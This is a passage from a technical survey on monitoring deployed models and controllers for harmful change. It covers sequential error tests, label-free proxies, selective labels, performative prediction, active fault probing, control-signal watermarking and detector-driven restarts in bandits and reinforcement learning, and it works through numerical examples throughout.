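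The size of the reference sample limits what the test can detect. With 1,000 reference examples, Podkopaev and Ramdas's upper bound on the reference error was about 2.5 points above the measured error. If the tolerance is 5 points, the deployed model's error has to rise by about 7.5 points before an alarm becomes likely, however many labels arrive after deployment.

### When a long good record delays the alarm

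The test uses the average error since deployment, so a long period of good performance can hide a new failure. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions with 5% error, the error then jumps to 20%, and the operator wants an alarm when it passes 10%. After m more predictions, the average is

(500 + 0.2m) / (10,000 + m)

This exceeds 10% only when m is greater than 5,000, by which time the model has made 1,000 more mistakes. After 100,000 good predictions, reaching 10% would take 50,000 bad ones. The confidence margin adds to the delay.

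Monitors that give more weight to recent errors are much faster. The table gives approximate delays for the same jump, ignoring random variation.

| Monitor | Predictions between the jump and the alarm |
|---|---|
| Average since deployment, with no confidence margin | more than 5,000 |
| Average of the last 500 predictions, with no confidence margin | 170 |
| DDM | 300 |
| ADWIN with δ = 5% | 310 |
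| E-detector with an average run length of at least 1,000 | 160 |
| The same bets, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 480 |

The last two rows use the gamblers from the section on streams of data, who here bet that the error rate is above 10%. Their bets are optimal for an error rate of 20%, so a designer who guessed the rate wrong would wait longer. The last row shows that a lifetime guarantee does not in itself require a delay of thousands of predictions. Most of that delay comes from averaging over the whole record.

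The faster monitors test for different things. DDM and ADWIN react to any clear increase, including one too small to matter. A fixed window is simple, but it discards the older data that would reveal a small, lasting increase. The bets test whether the error has exceeded 10% at any time, so a short period above 10% counts as a violation even if the long-run average is below it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets of this kind to test whether the expected error stays below a limit at every step.

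Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This ensures an average run length of at least 1/δ but no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) compares an interval computed forwards from the start with intervals computed backwards from the latest observation, and raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. The expected detection delay is shorter when the error has risen further.

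The average error rate since deployment is a suitable measure if an operator has promised a certain rate over a whole contract. Recent errors matter more when a model could injure patients now.

### Predicting errors when labels are missing

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing errors with estimates from a second model, which is trained to predict the first model's error from the inputs. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input on which the first one does badly.

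The second model's predictions are usually too inaccurate to average, so the method uses them only to flag records that probably have a large error. Let E be the true error, q the level above which it counts as large, and S = 1 if the method flags the record. With P₀ for the labelled calibration data and P_k for the data at step k, the bound is

average of P_k(E > q) ≥ average of P_k(S = 1) − P₀(S = 1, E ≤ q)

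If wrong flags have not become more common since calibration, the share of records with large errors is at least the share flagged now minus the share flagged wrongly during calibration. Suppose the method flagged 8% of the calibration records, 6% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it now flags 20%, at least 18% of the new records have large errors. A confidence sequence for the flagged share then turns this bound into an alarm.

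That proviso is the method's main assumption, and nobody can check it without labels. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, it held only about half the time. When it failed, the share of wrong flags had often risen by less than one percentage point, so the guarantee usually weakened only slightly.

In tests on thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures overstate how well both methods work, because a shift counted as harmful if the same method detected it when given the true errors. The two methods were therefore judged on different sets of shifts.

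Amoukou and colleagues ran a test on US census data using a common definition of harm. They trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. Flagging detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms, while averaging the predicted errors detected 1%. Flagging still missed about half of the harmful shifts, which is a serious weakness if the proxy is the only monitor.

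### Monitoring a model that keeps updating

A proxy calibrated before deployment may stop working when the model changes. Tent, for example, makes a model more confident over time, so a fixed uncertainty threshold would flag fewer and fewer mistakes. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to this case. Their proxy u is one minus the model's highest class probability. After each update, they run the new model on 1,000 stored, labelled examples and choose the threshold λ_k that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

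For a loss z between 0 and 1 and a cut-off τ between low and high losses, their bound is

average loss ≥ τ × [average of P_k(u > λ_k) − P₀(u > λ₀, z ≤ τ)]

For plain classification error, the factor τ drops out. The bound then requires that any increase in the frequency of wrong flags be no larger than the share of errors that the proxy misses. This is a weaker assumption than the one Amoukou and colleagues make.

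For classification error, this assumption is the bound itself with its terms rearranged, because the error rate equals the share of predictions flagged as errors, minus the share that were flagged but correct, plus the share that were wrong but not flagged. The proof shows that the alarm is valid if the bound holds, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Schirmer and colleagues tested several adaptation methods, including Tent, on ImageNet photographs, school yearbook portraits and satellite images. They tolerated a rise in error of up to 5 percentage points and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. Under severe artificial noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It also went off for the harmful shift in the portraits, but not for unshifted photographs or for satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. The assumption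 held for most time steps, with small violations early in some streams. Amoukou and colleagues' bound, designed for a fixed model, missed the severe noise for three of five methods.

They also deliberately made a model collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. The model soon gave every image the same label, and the alarm, with its tolerance set at 20 points, went off shortly afterwards. It is surprising that a proxy based on the failing model's confidence detected this, but the stored labels probably explain it. A model that always gives the same answer gets almost all of the stored examples wrong, so the best threshold is one that flags nearly everything. Fixed labelled data reveals damage to the model, as the stored images did in the section on collapse.

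### Confident mistakes

The stored examples come from the old regime, so they cannot show that the world has changed. In the earlier example, the method flagged 8% of all records, 6% correctly and 2% wrongly. If the model also made errors on another 4% that the method missed, its total error was 10%. Suppose a concept shift then raises the error to 30% without changing the inputs. The model is as confident as before, the method still flags 8%, and the lower bound on the error stays at 6%.

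The bound is still correct, because 30% is more than 6%, and the assumption also holds, because missed errors only make it easier to satisfy. But the monitor never raises an alarm. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, so a model that becomes confidently wrong can fail without violating any condition in the proof.

The opposite failure causes false alarms. If poor lighting makes a model less confident but its answers are still right, more of its correct answers are flagged, and the bound can exceed the true error.

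Some adaptation methods can also make confidence a poor proxy for error. They change only a network's last layer and rescale it at each step, which makes confidence almost the same for every image at first. With such a method, Schirmer and colleagues' alarm failed under severe noise. Replacing confidence with the distance between an image's internal representation and the nearest class gave a tighter bound. They needed labels to discover this, and an operator would too.

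Disagreement between models is another possible proxy. Detectron trains a new classifier to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it on new data. If the new classifier can disagree a lot, the deployed model may be unreliable. In Amoukou and colleagues' comparison on health-survey data, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. On the same data, flagging detected 74%, with 4% false alarms. Detectron can raise a false alarm when the data move to a region where the deployed model is still right but the old data do not rule out other answers.

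In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such false alarms. Their method, D3M, draws many plausible versions of the model's last layer and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with rates on pre-deployment data. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts, including on hospital records, but their proofs also depend on assumptions about the shift. D3M can't detect an increase in errors if the inputs stay the same, because the disagreement rate then stays the same too.

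### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate the new error rate directly. One is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new data:

estimated error = average of w(x) × error, with w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 40% to 70%, the estimated error rises from 9% to 12%. The new estimate is correct if each group's error rate has stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed, and that researchers have mostly studied them under strong assumptions about the source of the shift.

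*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a confidence-based estimate of the error rate with one based on optimal transport, which measures how far the model's predictions are from a reference distribution of classes. The researchers used the class frequencies from training as the reference, because the detector's own predictions become unreliable when it fails. Most of the optimal transport estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive to shifts in the predicted classes than the confidence-based estimates. An error of that size could still hide a 5-point increase, and the training frequencies may be out of date after label shift.

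More unlabelled data would not remove the need to assume what kind of shift has occurred. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that extra inputs can be used to estimate the distribution of the new inputs more precisely, but not to determine which labels go with them.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A small number of true labels can correct a bad proxy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model, or the deployed model itself, to generate synthetic labels for the unlabelled records. They then estimate the error as

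η × (synthetic error on unlabelled records) + (true error on labelled records) − η × (synthetic error on labelled records)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Take η = 1 and suppose that the synthetic labels suggest an error of 8% on 10,000 unlabelled records. On 400 labelled records, the true error is 17% but the synthetic labels suggest 7%. The estimate is 8 + 17 − 7 = 18%. The true labels have exposed the confident mistakes that the synthetic ones missed.

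The estimate is right on average for any η and any source of synthetic labels, so the limit on false alarms holds however good or bad the proxy is. But the labelled records must be a random sample of current data. If doctors check only the cases that look suspicious, the correction will be biased.

The proxy's quality still affects how many labels the operator needs. With a true error rate of 10%, a single label has a variance of 0.09. If the synthetic labels are right about whether the model erred 95% of the time, the variance of the correction is at most 0.05, so the operator needs about 45% fewer labels for the same precision. If they are right only 80% of the time, the variance can reach 0.20, which is higher than it would be without them. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η as data arrive. In their tests on images, language models and telecommunications, the combined method monitored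 models more accurately and quickly than the supervised and unsupervised alternatives.

### The case for valid monitoring in hospitals

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinical AI should be monitored with statistical tests that have stated error rates, instead of occasional manual checks by clinicians. By the time clinicians notice a decline, patients may already have been harmed. US Food and Drug Administration guidelines also emphasise statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. The paper does not test such monitoring in a hospital. Most of the tests it recommends compare one sample from before deployment with one from after it, so a hospital that repeated them every week would need a correction for repeated testing, or a sequential test, to keep the stated error rate.

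Dolin and colleagues also warn that average performance can hide harm to particular groups of patients. Suppose one group makes up 10% of patients and its error rate rises from 10% to 40%, while everyone else's stays at 10%. The overall error rate rises only to 13%, which a monitor with a 5-point tolerance would not flag. A separate monitor for the group could detect the increase, but more slowly, because it would receive only a tenth of the labels. Monitoring many groups would also require a Bonferroni correction, which would lengthen the delay further. Scarce labels are therefore most useful when the hospital decides in advance which groups it most needs to protect.

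## Changes hidden by the system's own behaviour

The monitors described so far rely on data that the system's own actions partly determine, and those actions can keep evidence of a change out of the data. A controller may correct for a fault so well that the controlled output stays on target. A robot may never use a joint that has weakened, and a lender cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

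### Feedback that compensates

Suppose a pump should deliver 10 litres per second and actually delivers g times what the controller commands, where g is 1 for a healthy pump. A controller with integral action keeps changing its command for as long as any error remains:

u(k+1) = u(k) + 0.2 × [10 − y(k)], with y(k) = g u(k)

The command u stops changing only when the flow y is exactly 10, so it settles at 10/g. If the pump suddenly loses half its strength, the flow drops to 5, but the error then shrinks by 10% per step and the flow is within 0.1 litres of the target after 38 steps. If the pump instead loses that strength steadily over 5,000 steps, the flow never falls more than about 0.02 litres short, which ordinary sensor noise would hide.

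| | Flow | Command | Highest possible flow if the command cannot exceed 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pump | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Pump at half strength | 10 | 20 | 12.5 |

The fault has used up most of the pump's reserve, but an operator who watches only the flow won't notice until someone asks for 15 litres. A monitor should therefore track the ratio of flow to command, which has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The drop doesn't identify the cause, because a blocked pipe would also require a higher command.

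The MH-96, the X-15-3's adaptive controller, hid faults in much the same way. NASA's 1971 report lists two lasting failures that affected the system's performance in 65 flights. The pilot noticed one and reported it as the aircraft being out of trim. Maintenance technicians found eight other failed electronic components, none of which had affected performance in flight. NASA attributed this to redundancy, fail-safe monitors and the adaptive gain. Each axis had two parallel channels, and when one failed, the gain changer in the other acted to restore the missing gain, so the aircraft could handle normally after losing its spare channel.

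The system also masked changes that pilots wanted to feel. Extending the landing gear normally disturbs an aircraft's trim, which confirms that the lever has worked, but the MH-96 cancelled the disturbance. It also removed the usual changes in stick force as the aircraft slowed down. Pilots began setting the trim to produce a nose-down motion before landing so they had to keep pulling on the stick, which restored some of the missing cue. In simulator tests, the system kept the handling acceptable at levels of stability where the aircraft was impossible to control without it.

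The MH-96's adaptive gain rose to make up for lost effectiveness, just as the pump's command had doubled. But it also rose in thin air and when there was little control activity, so a high gain was poor evidence of a fault.

### Dormant changes

Some faults leave no trace even in the commands. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if the system's current policy, its rule for choosing actions, never exercises the part that changed. Formally, a change in component i is dormant under policy π if

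P(trajectory | π, nothing has changed) = P(trajectory | π, component i has changed)

for every length of trajectory until the system receives a new task. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions.

The simplest case is an actuator that delivers only a fraction g of its command. If the policy always commands zero, the actuator delivers zero whether or not it is faulty. More generally, a fault doesn't change the probability of any trajectory if the policy never takes the actions that use the faulty part. That probability is a product with one factor for each action and one for each state that follows. The fault changes the state factors only after actions that use the faulty part, and the policy never takes those actions, so the product stays the same.

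Any alarm rule, however much data it uses, is therefore as likely to go off without the fault as with it. In the CUSUM delay formula, the information per observation is zero, so the delay is infinite. This is an extreme form of the insufficient excitation that lets an adaptive controller's parameters drift.

If the policy uses the actuator slightly, detection becomes possible but slow. For a command of size a and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, each observation provides

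I = [(1 − g)a]² / 2σ²

A command ten times as large therefore provides a hundred times as much information, so a short, deliberate test can reveal more than months of normal operation.

### Testing one actuator at a time

Nguyen and Huynh's method, Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport, sends brief test commands called pulses. It assumes that at most one actuator has failed, and works as follows:

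1. For each actuator, simulate a pulse on a healthy robot and on one where that actuator has 35% of its strength. The difference between the two responses is the fault's signature, h.
2. Choose the pulse expected to reduce the risk to future tasks the most, relative to its cost.
3. Run the pulse, subtract the healthy prediction from the observed response to get the residual r, and calculate how strongly r points in the direction of the signature: S = ⟨r, h⟩/‖h‖.
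4. Sort S into one of five bins and use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each actuator is the faulty one.
5. If that bin is more likely with the fault than without it, also use the size of the response to estimate the actuator's remaining strength. This condition is the evidence gate.
6. After an alarm, run up to two more tests to refine the estimate.

The robot then corrects each actuator's command by multiplying it by E[G]/E[G²], the best multiplier when the actuator's strength G is uncertain. The multiplier is 2.9 if the strength is certain to be 35%, but only 1.2 if 35% and 100% are equally likely. For each possible task, the method also calculates a lower bound on the corrected policy's score, which should hold at least 90% of the time. If the bound is below a required level, the method abstains and uses a fallback policy.

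Nguyen and Huynh tested it on six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one idle actuator dropped to 35% of its strength. They set the alarm threshold to give a 5% chance of a false alarm per trial. The table gives the share of faults the robot detected before its new task arrived.

| Robot | Actuators that might have failed | Random tests (%) | Best alternative method (%) | Nguyen and Huynh's method (%) |
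|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |

Much of the variation probably comes from the number of candidates. Each robot had time for only three to seven tests between the fault and the new task, so the humanoid could not test all 16 of its candidates. In a separate experiment on four of the robots, the detection rate was 20% with two tests after the fault, 48% with four and 69% with six.

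The robots' performance depended on more than detecting faults. On Hopper, the best alternative detected as many faults as Nguyen and Huynh's method, but its average score was 0.89 out of 1, while theirs was 0.99. All the methods used the same correction rule. The difference was that theirs also used the test pulses to estimate the actuator's strength.

### What the evidence gate costs

The gate is meant to prevent noise in a healthy actuator's response from producing a confident estimate of damage. To measure its effect, Nguyen and Huynh removed it in tests on two walking robots, with some faults milder than the one used for calibration and some more severe.

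| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Broken guarantees | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| Abstentions | 15.3% | 63.7% |
| Average error in estimated strength | 0.27 | 0.22 |

A guarantee is broken when a policy the method deploys scores below its lower bound. The gate reduced broken guarantees by 2.6 percentage points and increased abstentions by 48. That could be a reasonable trade if the fallback is nearly as good as the corrected policy and a broken guarantee is dangerous. In these tests, overall performance was slightly worse with the gate. The bound should fail at most 10% of the time, but it failed far more often both with and without the gate. That limit depends on the accuracy of the simulated model and the calibration, which did not cover these faults.

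The method also assumes that the response grows roughly in proportion to the loss of strength. On a simulated battery pack, whose response saturates, its corrections ranked fifth among eight methods. All the evidence comes from simulation, where each test can start from a saved state. A real robot might have to stop work and move to a safe position before each test.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

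Banks face a similar problem because they never observe repayment by applicants they refuse, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. The older medical term is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It arises because doctors establish who has a disease only among the patients they send for a definitive test.

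A model trained on such data learns P(Y | X, D = 1) instead of the intended P(Y | X), where X is the applicant's recorded details, Y the outcome and D = 1 the decision to lend (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). The two probabilities differ when loan officers use information missing from the records.

Suppose a group of loan applicants look identical on paper, but officers can tell in an interview whose job is secure. The 60% with secure jobs would default on 5% of loans, and the other 40% on 30%. At first the officers lend only to people with secure jobs.

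| | Default rate if everyone received a loan | Default rate the bank observes |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 15% | 5% |
| A recession doubles the risk for people with insecure jobs | 27% | 5% |
| No recession, but officers accept half of the people with insecure jobs | 15% | 11% |

In the second row, a recession has changed the world without changing the bank's data, so the change is dormant under the bank's lending policy. An error monitor would miss it, though it does no damage until the bank relaxes its rules. In the third row, the applicants are the same as before, but the bank's own decision has more than doubled the observed default rate, so an error monitor would raise an alarm.

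*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officers, since an applicant whom one officer refuses might have received a loan from another. This helps little with people whom every officer refuses. The 2018 paper suggests learning from the experts' decisions when they are very confident. But if the refused group has changed since the experts formed their opinion, the model will copy an outdated judgement.

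A more direct remedy is to lend to a few refused applicants chosen at random. The bank in the example refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 applicants. Lending to 2% of those refused would give 80 loans, of which about 24 would normally default, with a standard deviation of 4. After the recession about 48 would default, so the change would be obvious. Even in a normal year, the 24 defaults would hurt both the bank, which expected these loans to go badly, and the borrowers. The random choice matters because officers who picked the most promising refused applicants would again be selecting the data.

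### Predictions that change what they predict

Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. The data distribution then depends on the deployed model's parameters θ, so they write it as D(θ).

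Their simplest example is a biased coin, which we can read as a loan. A feature X is +1 for riskier borrowers and −1 for safer ones. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is

P(default | X) = ½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the real difference in risk and ε is the strength of the prediction's own effect. Retraining on the resulting data changes θ to μ + εθ. With μ and ε both 0.2, the riskier borrowers fare as follows:

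| θ of the model in use | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

When the bank deploys the second model, the default rate rises from 70% to 74%. A monitor with access to outcomes would correctly report a concept shift, but the bank's own model caused it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this special case outcome performativity. Only the outcomes respond to the model and the features stay fixed, so tests on inputs cannot detect the shift.

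The model's own effect can also hide a real change. If μ falls from 0.20 to 0.16 on the day the bank deploys the second model, the default rate stays at 50 + 16 + 4 = 70%. The borrowers have become safer, but the higher interest rates have cancelled the improvement.

In this example, retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the prediction matches the outcome it helps to produce. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is sufficiently curved and smooth and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

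The model with the lowest error can differ from the stable one. In this example, the lowest-error model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33 and predicts a default rate of 83% for riskier borrowers when the actual rate is 77%. Its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. A bank that minimised this error would make its riskier customers default more often.

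Perdomo and colleagues assume that D never changes, so the same model deployed at two different times produces the same data. An operator could test this assumption by keeping an old model in use for a small random share of cases. If the old model's results change, the cause is probably outside the model, unless the new model's decisions also affect those cases. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions as a separate problem.

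### Choosing a test signal

Random loans and test pulses are both forms of probing. Control engineers call this approach active fault diagnosis, and they call a probing signal added to the commands an auxiliary signal.

Whether probing helps depends on the fault. Sheikhi and colleagues explain that, in a linear system with a perfect model, the commands don't affect how well a monitor can estimate an additive fault. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees high does so whether the heater is on or off. A multiplicative fault, such as lost actuator strength, is visible only in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so probing helps. Probing also helps when the model is uncertain. One of their examples is a machine that attaches tiny wires to chips, where important faults can be deviations of less than 0.1%.

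Adding a suitable signal to a system's input is more useful when the system is under feedback control. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) simulates such a system, with candidate models that differ only slightly and one parameter between 2.00 and 2.04. The correct model could not be identified reliably without an added signal, but with a signal of limited energy the method identified it after 400 steps and the outputs stayed close to their targets.

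The designer wants the signal of limited size that makes the healthy and faulty responses differ most. This problem has exact solutions for two simple linear models. With more models or more complicated constraints, it usually has many local optima, and a standard search may stop at a poor one. Münster (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, designs the signal to maximise the chance that a specific detector, the generalised likelihood ratio test, detects a changed parameter.

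A larger probing signal shortens the detection delay but disturbs the system more. *Optimal Active Fault Detection in Inverter-Based Grids* (2022) limits the disturbance by capping the signal's size and adding the signal only when the current that the controller requests from a power converter approaches the limit that protects the equipment. This passive measurement triggers the probe, which then tests for a fault. The method would not work for a fully dormant fault, which does not show up in the passive measurement.

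### Dual control

An auxiliary signal is added to a controller designed for something else. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed choosing each command both to move the system towards its target and to learn how the system behaves, which he called dual control. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts this with ordinary adaptive control, which uses only past observations. A dual controller also accounts for what it will be able to observe later.

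In a simple example, an idle actuator has a current target of zero. There is a 90% chance that it has full strength and a 10% chance that it has half strength. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A later task will require an output of 10. The loss is the squared error, excluding the noise.

| Test command now | Cost now | Expected cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
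| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 |

A controller that optimises only for the current target sends a command of zero and learns nothing. A command of 1 incurs an immediate penalty but almost eliminates the later error. A command of 2 incurs four times that penalty and provides hardly any more useful information. If no later task used the actuator, the best command would be zero.

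Probing is worthwhile only if the controller's commands affect its later uncertainty. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes this condition formally as the dual effect. If the unknown were a constant sensor bias instead of the actuator's strength, every command would reveal it equally well, so there would be no dual effect and no reason to probe.

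Real problems are rarely small enough to solve exactly. An exact solution has to consider every observation that might follow each command, and the best response to each, so designers use approximations. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) presents a method that directs exploration at the parameters that matter most for control, while keeping the system stable for all parameter values that are still plausible given the data.

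That stability requirement addresses the main risk of probing, which is that the system's response is not yet known. A harmless command for a healthy machine may be dangerous for a damaged one, and a test at the wrong frequency can excite dynamics missing from the model. The MH-96 in effect probed constantly, raising its gain until a small oscillation showed how much control the tail surfaces had. On the X-15-3's fatal last flight, the same mechanism sustained a violent oscillation.

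### A secret signal in the commands

Deliberate interference can also hide a change. Sheikhi and colleagues mention attacks on power grids that imitate the grid's normal fluctuations. More generally, someone who can alter a plant's readings may be able to keep every residual within its usual range.

A defender can respond by adding a small, secret random signal to the commands, a technique known as watermarking. Genuine readings contain the plant's response to this signal, while readings that were invented or recorded earlier lack it, even if they look normal in every other respect. The monitor therefore calculates the correlation between the readings and the signal and raises an alarm if the correlation disappears.

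Suppose the watermark's effect on the readings has a standard deviation one tenth that of the normal noise. The correlation is then about 0.1 for genuine readings and zero for false ones. After 3,600 readings its standard error is about 0.017, so a threshold of 0.05 is three standard errors from both values. With ten readings per second, this takes six minutes. The watermark increases the variance of the readings by only 1%. Doubling the watermark's size would cut the time to a minute and a half but raise the increase in variance to 4%.

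The defender has to generate a new signal each time, because a repeating pattern would also appear in old recordings. The check also fails if the signal leaks. A missing watermark shows only that the readings no longer respond to the commands. A frozen sensor or a loose actuator would have the same effect, so someone still has to inspect the plant.

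## Joining the detector to the learner: restarts, probing and fallback

The adaptation rule determines how the system responds when a detector raises an alarm. The mildest response is to discard old data and continue learning, and the most drastic is to take control away from the learner.

| Response | When it suits | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Discard data from before the estimated change point | New data arrive quickly | Noisier estimates for a while |
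| Restart learning from scratch | Most of what the system learned may now be wrong | The system has to learn everything again |
| Switch to a stored model | The regime has occurred before, as winter does | Errors from a model that fits the wrong season |
| Reconfigure the controller | Isolation has identified a faulty sensor or actuator | Loss of a working component |
| Hand over to a fallback | The cause is unknown, or an error could be dangerous | Worse performance until the learner takes over again |

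Reconfiguration changes which sensors and actuators a controller uses, or puts a correction between the old controller and the damaged machine. For example, it can replace a failed thermometer's reading with the average reading from two working thermometers. If a pump has lost half its strength, a correction that doubles every command makes it respond like a healthy pump, so the controller doesn't have to relearn anything. The correction can't restore the pump's lost capacity.

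A system can also respond in stages, starting with the action that is easiest to undo. For example, a controller using CUSUM could switch to its fallback when the statistic crosses a low threshold, and erase what it has learned only if the statistic crosses a higher one soon afterwards. When the shift is large, waiting for the higher threshold adds little delay.

### Why a restarting learner has to probe

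Researchers have studied restarts most closely in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. The simplest case is the bandit problem, in which the system chooses one of several actions, called arms, in each round and usually sees only that arm's reward. In full reinforcement learning, an action also affects the state, or situation, in which the system makes its next choice.

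The usual measure of loss when the regime can change is dynamic regret:

R(T) = Σ [best expected reward in round t − expected reward of the action taken in round t]

summed over T rounds, where T is the horizon. The comparison is with a player who always knows the best action for the current regime.

Suppose arm A gives a reward 60% of the time and arm B 40%. A good learner soon plays A almost every time. If A's rate then drops to 30%, the drop shows up in the learner's rewards. A rise in B's rate to 90% would be nearly dormant under the learner's policy, meaning it would barely affect those rewards, because the learner hardly ever plays B.

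*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a separate change detector and a schedule of forced exploration. The schedule covers a set of actions chosen so that any detectable change affects the reward of at least one of them. This set can be much smaller than the full list. If a website shows 10 of its 100 products at a time and records the response to each, ten displays are enough to check all 100.

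### How often to probe

Probing more often shortens the detection delay but wastes more rounds on inferior actions. Let α be the share of rounds spent probing, N the number of changes, and C the number of probes needed to detect one. Suppose a wasted round costs at most 1. Probing then costs up to αT in total. Collecting C probes takes C/α rounds, so the delays cost up to NC/α. The combined loss is

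L(α) = αT + NC/α

Setting the derivative T − NC/α² to zero gives

α = √(NC/T), and L = 2√(NCT)

At the best probing rate, probing and detection delay cause equal losses. The following figures are for 100,000 rounds with 10 changes, each taking 50 probes to detect.

| Share of rounds spent probing | Cost of probing | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| 7% | 7,000 | 7,100 | 14,100 |
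| 30% | 30,000 | 1,700 | 31,700 |

The probing rate doesn't have to be exact, since doubling or halving the best rate raises the loss by only 25%. But the formula requires N, which a designer seldom knows. One solution is to start with the rate for one change and raise it after each restart, using α_k = √(kC/T) after restart number k − 1. If the detector works, the delays then add at most about 2√(NCT) to the loss, and the probing adds about √(NCT). The total is at most about 50% more than if N were known in advance.

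### DARLING

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, apply this scheme to reinforcement learning. The name stands for Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning. The system acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and the rewards or the effects of actions can change abruptly between episodes. DARLING works as follows:

1. In most episodes, run a standard learning algorithm and update it as usual.
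2. At regular intervals, override the learner for one episode and choose every action at random.
3. For each combination of state, action and step that occurs in a probing episode, record the reward. For each possible next state, also record a 1 if the system moved there and a 0 if it did not.
4. After each new entry, test whether the average of that record has changed.
5. If any test raises an alarm, finish the episode, restart the learner, empty all the records and increase the probing rate.

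The test is the generalised likelihood ratio rule, except that the average before the change is unknown too. For a record of n values split at point j, the evidence for a change is

j × kl(m₁, m) + (n − j) × kl(m₂, m)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after the split, m is the overall average, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The learner never receives the probing data, which wastes information but preserves any performance guarantee for the standard algorithm between restarts. The detector, however, may also use the learner's data without making the design less modular, according to *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025).

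The proof divides failures into false alarms, where a restart comes before the next change, and late detections, where the restart comes more than an allowed delay after the change. Each record adds to the chance of a false alarm. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are SAH reward records and S²AH transition records, or 4,400 in total for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. If each has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the chance of a false alarm before a given change is at most 4,400δ. The proof assumes that any failure causes the maximum possible loss, so δ has to be tiny. That assumption is pessimistic, because in practice a false alarm loses only the time needed to relearn.

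If neither failure occurs, the remaining loss comes from the detection delay, the probing episodes and the relearning after each restart. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's total loss grows as √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can achieve a lower rate in the worst case. Their guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to find each one before the next occurs.

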